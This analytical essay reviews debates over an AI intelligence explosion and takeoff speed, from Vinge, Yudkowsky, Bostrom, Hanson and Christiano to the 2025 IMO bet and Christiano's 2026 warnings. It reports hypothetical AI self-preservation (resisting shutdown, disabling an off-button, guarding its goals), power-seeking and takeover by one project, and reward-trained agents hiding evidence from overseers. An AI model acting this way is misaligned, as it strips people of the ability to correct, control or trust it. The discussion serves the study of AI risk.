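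Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that your driver wants you to catch your flight and a 10% chance that the driver wants you to miss it. If the driver is mediocre and achieves either aim 70% of the time, the probability that you catch the flight is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. If the driver always succeeds, it is 90%. More skill can't raise it further, because the only remaining uncertainty is about what the driver wants. Similarly, as an AI system becomes more capable, more of our uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about its goals.

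Arbital suggests reducing that uncertainty by looking for a simple description of what an agent's past actions have achieved and treating it as a likely goal. This works for a thermostat or a chess player, which face similar situations repeatedly. It is riskier for a system that is gaining new abilities, since two different goals can lead to the same behaviour until the system has an option that serves only one of them.

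We can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its final goal. In Arbital's example, people find a well-designed alien machine and see that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. Many goals require energy, so we may know an agent's intermediate aims better than its final ones. This idea, called instrumental convergence, supports forecasts such as "the system will try to acquire resources", but not forecasts of what the system will finally do with them.

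The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more ambitious approach in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes from the 1998 discussion. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they can influence what these minds value. The future would then settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each the best possible according to some plausible set of values. But this prediction is reliable only to the extent that builders can give a system the values they intend.

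Chess is also an unusually favourable case because everyone knows the rules and nothing outside the board counts. In the open world, a smarter agent may use facts that people haven't discovered, and they might not recognise its strategy as a winning one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's contributors, again quoted by Yampolskiy, note that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth. Knowing the goal also doesn't always let us predict the outcome. If two equally strong champions play each other, we know both want to win but can't say who will.

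### Dates, speed, behaviour and limits

Vinge's argument doesn't rule out a good forecast of when an intelligence explosion will start, but such forecasts have been poor for other reasons. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past predictions, found that people tend to place the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away, and that no group of forecasters stood out. The middle of Vinge's own predicted range was about 25 years away when he wrote.

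How fast AI will improve is harder to foresee once AI systems do the research, because it depends partly on discoveries that people have not thought of. But it also depends on how long experiments take and how quickly ideas become harder to find, and people can study both beforehand. Vinge's views on speed came mostly from analogy. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he asked how long the transition would last and listed a soft takeoff, lasting years, as one possibility. In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, which Gizmodo quotes, he argued that a transition within hours was possible, citing fast-spreading computer worms and the rise of early humans among the other animals. Neither comparison measures how quickly AI research could improve AI.

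The thesis applies most directly to behaviour. Nobody should expect to list in advance everything a superhuman system might do, so a safeguard that blocks only the dangers its designers thought of is likely to have gaps. If the system's goal is known, a forecast of the result can be more reliable, but it doesn't cover how the system gets there. A driver may get a passenger to the airport by running every red light, for example, and many of the harms people worry about would occur on the way to a goal.

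In the same 1998 discussion, as Yampolskiy reports, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics let us rule out some futures. If our present physics is right, even a superintelligence could not send signals faster than light. Such laws limit how far an intelligence explosion could go, but the limits are probably too distant to be of much practical help. An explosion could stop far below them because of some obstacle in chips, data or algorithms. Whether a smarter researcher could get around that obstacle is the sort of thing Vinge thought we could not foresee.

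## The friendly-AI tradition and the sudden, local explosion

Yudkowsky agrees with Vinge that nobody can predict a superhuman mind's individual actions. He draws the more practical conclusion that if the outcome depends on such a mind's goals, people should settle those goals before they build it. He and others developed a theory of the intelligence explosion around this idea. They expected the explosion to be sudden, to happen inside a single project, and to go well or badly depending on the goals of one system.

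### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefit people without harming them. He included systems far beyond human ability, which rules out many safeguards. A designer can't rely on the system being too limited to find a loophole, or on its believing something false, because both safeguards fail as the system improves. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force.

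He preferred to give a system goals rather than rules, and illustrated the difference with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would share that aim and find out which side is safer, so it would do the right thing even if its programmers belonged to the mistaken faction. This is hard for the programmers, who must give the system the standards people would use to recognise a mistake.

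Yudkowsky also saw a race between progress in building AI and progress in making it Friendly. Alex_Altair, in *Creating Friendly AI*, summarises the argument that faster computers let programmers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but don't help much with making it Friendly. Cheaper chips therefore make dangerous AI relatively easier to build. Even so, the 2001 text's list of policies marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign.

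### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Good had left open how large each round of improvement would be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made this its central question. An AI can use its intelligence to develop better algorithms or obtain more or faster computers, and so become more intelligent. Yudkowsky called the gains from doing this repeatedly the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

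He illustrated them with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

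The pile was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without them k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling would still have taken about 1,150 rounds, but the rounds would have been over a thousand times shorter. Someone who only extrapolated from the meter readings would have had no warning of the difference. Fermi was safe because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the design of minds that well. He offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence that AI would behave the same way.

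He describes three possible outcomes. In the "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. For example, if a million units of work yield only their base-2 logarithm, about 20 units, reinvesting those gives 1,000,020 units of work, whose logarithm is still about 20. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy, but no single system gets far ahead of the others. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

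### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky expects an explosion mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. If each step up in intelligence were far harder than the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. The fossil record shows no such slowdown. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

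Brain size supports the same conclusion. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If better mental algorithms had made additional brain tissue less useful, evolution should have favored using that energy elsewhere. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms seem to have made additional brain tissue more useful.

Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection probably came to act more strongly on intelligence, but argues that this could not have hidden much of a rise in difficulty. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is 875 generations. Mutations with tiny benefits would mostly have disappeared, so the ones that built the human brain must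 each have raised fitness a fair amount. He concedes that a mutation's effect on fitness can differ from its effect on intelligence, for example if people competed to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer.

The last step of the argument is to "fold in" this curve. Natural selection acted on human intelligence from outside, and its pressure didn't depend on how intelligent our ancestors had become. An AI working on itself would get better at improving itself as its intelligence increased. If steady selection pressure produced steady gains in intelligence, the AI's growing ability to improve itself should make its gains accelerate.

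This is reasonable evidence against a very early fizzle, but it covers only the evolution from ape to human. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason why the difficulty should jump just above our level, and that people are so bad at tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads that there must be room to improve. He may be right, but we can't infer from this how fast that room would run out. Evolution could also test vast numbers of designs in parallel, whereas each experiment AI researchers run needs computing power and time.

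He hoped formal models would eventually answer a few such questions yes or no, though not predict a growth rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is a more recent attempt. It uses data on AI software instead of fossils and finds that returns are probably high enough for progress to accelerate.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience and put the question of speed into one equation:

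dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", how strongly it resists improvement. None of the three has an agreed unit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, stresses that Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute.)

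At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. The system starts to supply most of it at a point Bostrom calls the "crossover", and after that O grows as I grows. In the simplest version, the system does all the work and O equals I, so how I grows depends only on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is a constant, k, then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = I₀e^(t/k), where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69k. If k is one year, it doubles about every eight months as long as the assumptions hold.

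Now suppose that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, so that R = 1/I. Then dI/dt = I². Rearranging gives dI/I² = dt, and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = t, or

I = I₀/(1 − I₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/I₀, so growth is singular.

Recalcitrance could also rise, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Benthall (2017) shows in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that growth is only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and he sees no explosion in that case. His mathematics is correct, but he is wrong that Bostrom's book never mentions rising recalcitrance. The table compares four assumptions, each starting from I = 1 with O = I.

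| Recalcitrance | Solution | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | no finite value after t = 1 |
| Constant at 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | about 22,000 |
| Rises as √I | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 36 |
| Rises as I | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |

Apart from the first, the four curves are close together early on, but they later differ enormously. We therefore can't use the equation to predict whether there will be an explosion until we know how recalcitrance behaves.

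Bostrom's reason for considering the singular case is weak. He supposes that a roughly constant human effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with past progress in computing. This would mean that recalcitrance had been falling in inverse proportion to capacity. Once the system's own effort matches that of the people, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capacity becomes infinite 18 months after the match. But the effort behind computing grew as the industry added researchers and money. If effort doubled as often as capacity did, the same record implies constant recalcitrance, and if effort grew faster, it implies rising recalcitrance. Ord adds that growth can't be singular unless the time for one round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero.

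Bostrom also gave more concrete reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. There might be a "content overhang", in which a system that had just learned to read well could absorb a whole library within weeks. There might also be a hardware overhang, if enough computers existed to run the new system in huge numbers. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of the book, objects that both had probably been used up already and could happen only once. The objection about content looks stronger now, because developers train language models on much of the internet's text from the start. Bostrom allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which would be hard to scale up cheaply. He did not rule out a takeoff lasting decades, but thought one lasting minutes to days, or months to years, more likely.

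Benthall also argues that a program can only improve its predictions so far by rewriting itself, and he considers prediction essential to intelligence. Rewriting can make its calculations faster or more accurate, but only up to the limits of its hardware and perfect accuracy. Beyond that it needs better data, which rewriting can't provide. These limits may lie far above human ability, so they don't rule out an explosion. MIRI notes that a researcher who thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But MIRI accepts that such a researcher might have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator, and the need for data from the outside world could slow self-improvement in the same way.

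### Unknown date, conditional outcome

Yudkowsky is far less confident about when an explosion would start. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" he wrote in 2013. Supercomputers had reached the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain in 2008, earlier than he expected, but human-level AI did not follow. The date also depends on insights, which are unpredictable, so predicting hardware progress is not enough to predict the date.

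The level of capability at which an explosion would start is also uncertain. Yudkowsky thought it would take far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since a system might be skilled at computer science and poor at most other things. He guessed that the threshold lay well below a very fast artificial copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. He could not name the best warning sign that a project was about to take off.

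The tradition's claims about what would happen afterwards are firmer, and they rest on two ideas about goals. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Bostrom stated the thesis formally, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Yudkowsky argues for orthogonality by describing how such an agent could be built. A system that is very good at working out how many paperclips each action would lead to could be connected to machinery that carries out whichever action leads to the most. The result would be a highly capable agent whose only goal is paperclips.

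The danger then comes from instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced goal-driven system, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program in these behaviours, because each helps with almost any task. The system would also protect its goals from change. For example, a paperclip maximiser would resist an edit that made it value human happiness, because the edit would lead to fewer paperclips.

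Together these ideas imply that if a system becomes powerful enough to shape the future, the future will largely reflect its goals, and that unless those goals include human welfare, people will probably lose the resources they need to live. Yudkowsky adds that human values are complicated, and that goals close to them may still produce a future of little value. He compares this to dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him. He therefore thinks a fast takeoff makes the result depend more on what people do beforehand, but he doesn't regard it as bad in itself.

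Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It implies that high intelligence wouldn't automatically make a machine kind, but not that training tends to produce bad goals. Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek power depends on their pursuing goals consistently over long periods, so it applies much less to a program that answers a question and stops.

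### Why one project might win

Bostrom asked whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The answer depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is. If two projects are a week apart, the leader is about 18% more capable when capability doubles every month, but 128 times as capable when it doubles every day. If a takeoff lasts only days, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts, whereas several projects can go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time.

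Besides speed, Yudkowsky listed other conditions that would keep an explosion local: few leading projects, secrecy about methods, and AI designs so different that one system can't use another's improvements. If systems were similar and traded their discoveries, the whole economy of AIs might take off together. He leaned towards the local version because he expected very large returns, but the fast progress of chess programs after developers began sharing their code made him take the shared version more seriously. He argued the point at length with Hanson, and later with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, with whom he also made a bet.

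A shared explosion could still be dangerous for people. Improvements that spread easily between AI systems would not transfer to human brains, so people could fall behind all of those systems at once.

### Getting the goals right first

If a runaway system will defend whatever goals it has, its designers must give it good goals before takeoff. Friendly-AI researchers divided this task into several problems.

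One question was what goals the AI should have. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow their present wishes. This would avoid making the moral opinions of one generation of programmers permanent. But the proposal didn't specify how to compute these extrapolated wishes, and the result might depend on the method used or on whose wishes were included. If the extrapolated wishes still conflicted, the AI would have little to act on.

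Another problem was how to keep goals stable while a system rewrites itself. A cautious AI might approve a successor only after proving that the successor's actions would be safe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem obstructs this approach. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI can't fully trust a successor that reasons just as it does. It can trust one that uses a weaker system of proof, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, and so on. MIRI's researchers found partial ways around this problem. Their 2016 work on "logical induction" described a method that assigns probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later estimates, but it needs far too much computing power to be practical.

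The third was corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong showed why this is hard for a system that maximises a score. Suppose the system expects 100 points for finishing its task and none for shutting down when someone presses a button. It then gains by disabling the button. If shutting down is worth 200 points, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Compensating the system so that both outcomes are worth 100 removes both incentives, but it also leaves the system with no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successor. They found no proposal that met all their requirements.

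This research stated some important problems clearly, and many of its terms are still in use, but it did not produce a method for building a Friendly AI. Most of its results concern idealised agents with explicit goals and formal proofs, while today's systems are neural networks whose goals, if they have any, nobody wrote down. Yudkowsky had also recognised that careful projects would be at a competitive disadvantage to reckless ones, because making an AI verify every change to itself would slow a project down, perhaps by a lot.

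### From research to a halt

In 2020, MIRI reported that a newer and mostly unpublished line of research had largely failed. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide stop to large AI training runs, and in 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its main plan is now for governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the kind of measure that had been given a minus sign in 2001.

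Part of the reason was a change in how AI is made. The 2013 paper described how an AI might start an explosion by understanding and redesigning its own algorithms. It also mentioned a cruder trigger, in which somebody with money uses unprecedented computing power to run algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". This is much closer to how developers produced today's models, although people did the scaling and no single system has yet moved far ahead of the others.

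Yudkowsky has also come to think that AI may become dangerous through ordinary improvement, without recursive self-improvement. In 2017 he drew attention to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It learned by playing against itself, using a method its designers had set in advance. If general abilities can rise in a similar way, a training run could produce a superhuman system directly.

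This makes his warning less dependent on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, because a fizzle would be less reassuring if human researchers could reach superintelligence anyway. But it also means that evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. Go has exact rules and an unlimited supply of practice games, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about abilities that require experience of the wider world. In his 2013 scenario, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to solve protein structure prediction on its way to building molecular machines. Instead, DeepMind's specialised program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and no takeoff followed.

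In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that developers can't choose the goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it rather than design it in detail. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to look just as strange to the trainers once a system has enough power to act on them. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban.

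The comparison with evolution supports the claim that goals can differ from what the training process rewarded. It is weaker support for near-certain extinction, because developers can test a model and retrain it, while there was no comparable way to check and correct people's motives during evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the test that matters comes only when a system can win against humanity, and that nobody can safely rehearse it beforehand.

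### Do language models already know what people value?

Davis raised an early version of a now common objection. An AI that could manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, so why should it be hard to make the AI follow that morality? MIRI answered that understanding a motive is different from having it. A person can work out what a stranger wants without wanting the same thing.

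Language models have made the objection stronger. They learn from text what people approve of, and can often apply it sensibly to cases that nobody wrote down. In 2013, Yudkowsky listed the transfer of human values into an AI as one of two main design problems, and part of that problem now looks easier than the tradition had suggested. Developers can train a model to act on the idea of kindness it has already learned, instead of having to define kindness in code.

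Defenders of the tradition say they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. MIRI drew this distinction in its answer to Davis, before modern language models existed, so it isn't just an after-the-fact excuse. But the distinction leaves them with a narrower claim, that training a model to behave well will not reliably make it value what people value.

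Good behaviour in tests can't show that a system has the right goals, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. MIRI also points out that a system with the wrong goals can be just as capable as one with the right ones. Developers may therefore miss the problem, whereas they will notice and fix poor vision because it causes obvious mistakes and makes the system less useful.

This problem is more serious if takeoff is fast. If reaching superintelligence took only a few days, developers might not discover a hidden flaw until it was too late to correct. If it took years, flawed goals would have more chances to show up in systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and developers could learn from them. They could not learn this way about flaws that appear only once a system is strong enough to act on them successfully.

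## The case for a gradual and widely shared takeoff

Robin Hanson repeatedly disputed Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would outpace the rest of the world. They argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book, along with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. Hanson expects AI to improve through the work of many teams, none of which gets far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback, later made the gradual view more testable.

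### Many small innovations

Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. In this picture, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) describes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, various people invent things over decades or centuries, building on earlier inventions, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Ideas also spread between teams because researchers publish, change employers and take rivals' products apart, so a team rarely keeps an advantage for long. A team that isolates itself to protect its secrets loses access to everyone else's ideas.

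One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to the loop in Good's argument. The tools were excellent, but the team did not outpace the computer industry, which absorbed the team's ideas over the following decades. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak to count, because better tools for writing and filing did not improve the engineers' brains.

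In a live debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson (2011) wrote afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. AI could become a thousand times better through about 700 improvements of 1% each, or through ten doublings of its ability. A leader with ten secret 1% improvements is about 10% ahead of its rivals, while a leader with one secret doubling is 100% ahead and might use that lead to find the next doubling first.

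Events since then partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. This one general idea improved AI on many subjects at once, which fits Yudkowsky's account better than Hanson's. But the idea was public and rivals adopted it, as Hanson would have expected, and OpenAI, rather than Google, first turned it into a chatbot with a mass audience.

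### Three eras of growth

Hanson divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady exponential growth rate. The figures below are his estimates, rounded. The last row shows how fast today's economy would grow if its growth rate jumped by as much as it did in either of the two earlier transitions.

| Era | Time to double | Faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
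| Farming | about 1,000 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 65 times |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 to 12 weeks | 65 to 250 times |

Hanson usually speaks of the economy doubling about every month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, meaning software copies of scanned human brains, which could do people's jobs and which factories could turn out as fast as they could make computers. Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expects growth far beyond anything in history. They disagree mostly about whether it would happen in one project or across the whole economy.

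Two changes of era are a very small sample, and the population figures for foragers are not much better than guesses. We also lack a mechanism behind the pattern that would let us predict when the next change is due. History gives only limited reassurance that a takeoff would be widely shared. No single village or British firm took over the world through farming or steam, but farmers displaced foragers across most of the planet, and industrial countries colonised much of the rest of the world.

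### Christiano's definition

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, quotes this test in its own study of the question.

World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If it grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%, it increases by a factor of 2.2 in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If it grows by only 3% in each of those four years and then by 100%, the takeoff is fast.

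"Slow" is a misleading word for a gradual takeoff. Bostrom used it for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and most of what Christiano calls slow would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms, which means months or years. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Alexander (2023) compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

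AI Impacts also applied the test to estimates of past world output. Almost every doubling in the record followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. The only apparent exceptions come from the millennia after 10,000 BC, when the estimates are weakest. This mildly supports Christiano, since the Industrial Revolution passed his test, but nothing in the record resembles the automation of research.

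### Slightly worse versions come first

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is that people can usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a machine before they can build the machine itself. If the worse version is worth a lot of money, somebody will build and sell it. So before there is AI that could make the world economy grow by 100% a year, there should be AI that could make it grow by, say, 50%. He thought the gap was likely to be years, rather than months or decades. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is very good at it. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

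Christiano said that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, and someone who expects a fast takeoff may also expect a different date.

A more basic objection comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, with smaller but similar brains. Yet people build spacecraft, while chimpanzees build nothing much more complicated than a stick for catching termites. If a modest change in the brain made that much difference, a modest change in an AI system might do the same, and the slightly worse version would be almost useless.

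Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for skill at science and technology, which would have done little for an animal with no culture to build on. Once our ancestors could accumulate knowledge, selection began to favour the abilities this requires, and those abilities improved quickly. He attributed the jump to this change in selection. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the weak forms of those abilities before the strong ones.

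I think this reply mostly answers the claim that intelligence *must* jump, but it leaves two gaps. First, developers also get abilities they did not aim for, such as translation from a model trained to predict text. Second, a weak form of an ability may have no market. The Wright brothers went from no flight to flight in a day. Christiano replied that their plane was of little use until many people had improved it a great deal, by which time aviation was an industry. That holds for aeroplanes, but it may not hold for AI, which could help design its own successor.

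### What output can hide

Even if AI improves gradually, economic growth may speed up abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could grow quickly for a long time as a small part of the economy and have little effect on total output until it was about to overtake everything else. For example, if AI accounts for 2% of an economy and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by about 21% in the first year and 151% in the second. If both parts had always grown at those rates, output would have risen by only about 35% in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

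The test can also miss the danger. People might lose control of AI systems before those systems had any large effect on output, and then there may never be a year when the human economy doubles. Yudkowsky's allies made this point when they gave the four-year doubling a low probability. Such a doubling requires AI to become powerful enough to double output in four years and the world to survive long enough to record it.

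Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a different measure. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. She suspects that many people who now expect human-level AI soon but don't worry much about it assume this number would be low. Assuming a low number means expecting a gradual takeoff that starts early, which is different from thinking that AI is far away.

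### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of late 2021 looking for a forecast that would separate their views. This was surprisingly hard because they had similar expectations for the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano later treated the two probabilities as exactly 8% and 16%. He separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

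Only credit as a forecaster was at stake, not money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, someone who had trusted them equally would have reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it didn't happen, that person would have reason to trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 to 84). Christiano soon added that such large changes in trust would be unreasonable in practice, since neither had thought very carefully about the question.

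In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an experimental language model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reported a gold-level result. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest.

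Yudkowsky and Christiano differed slightly on the terms of their bet. They borrowed the conditions from an existing contest for AI developers, which required the system to be publicly released beforehand. Yudkowsky had set that requirement aside and stood by "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he preferred to count only an AI built before the Olympiad took place. He eventually confirmed the result, the market resolved to yes, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

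Christiano had said beforehand that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on smooth scaling. He had also said that he would change his mind somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and it didn't solve them. He warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was little investment and almost no trend to extend.

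This last caveat seems right to me. Both men thought the result unlikely, and one reader who put it at 30% did better than either. The medal also doesn't look like a sudden jump, since Google DeepMind had reached silver level a year earlier. The result is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve, but much weaker evidence about whether it improves in leaps.

### What a gradual takeoff would do for control

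If weaker versions come first, their flaws serve as warnings, and the evidence might persuade governments and companies that had ignored theoretical arguments. Researchers can also try a method of training or monitoring on this year's systems, see how it fails, and fix it before next year's systems arrive. Researchers in the friendly-AI tradition, by contrast, expected to have only one attempt at making AI safe.

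In a gradual takeoff, a system slightly better than people at research could also work on aligning the next system, while people could still check much of its work. Christiano's hopes for alignment relied heavily on this kind of bootstrapping. It requires each step to be small enough that overseers can keep up with the systems they oversee, which is why continuity mattered so much to him.

Hanson puts less weight on goals. If power is spread among many AI systems that trade with one another, he would rather rely on law and property rights, which already let people with different values live together. But an economy that doubles every month would leave human courts and legislatures very little time to respond. People would also depend on the machines to keep respecting the laws even when the machines no longer needed human help to enforce them.

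A widely shared takeoff also has drawbacks. When many projects are close together, a project that slows down for safety can expect the others to pass it. The leakage that stops one project from dominating also makes it hard for a careful project to prevent less careful ones from using its work.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a model. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented his warning as news partly because he had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff.

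He thinks full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. After that, the feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence "very uncertain". Algorithms could then improve more in six months than they have since the transformer was introduced, and he believes the result would be superintelligence. Meanwhile, companies train their AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

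By November Christiano was more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In lectures in Toronto that month, he compared the chance of an AI takeover on the fastest possible path to a coin flip (80,000 Hours, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). One reason for the change was a surge of mathematical results from AI systems in October. He called it an "alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

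Christiano has changed his forecast of when transformative AI will arrive more clearly than his belief in a gradual takeoff. In 2022 he gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world a decade earlier.

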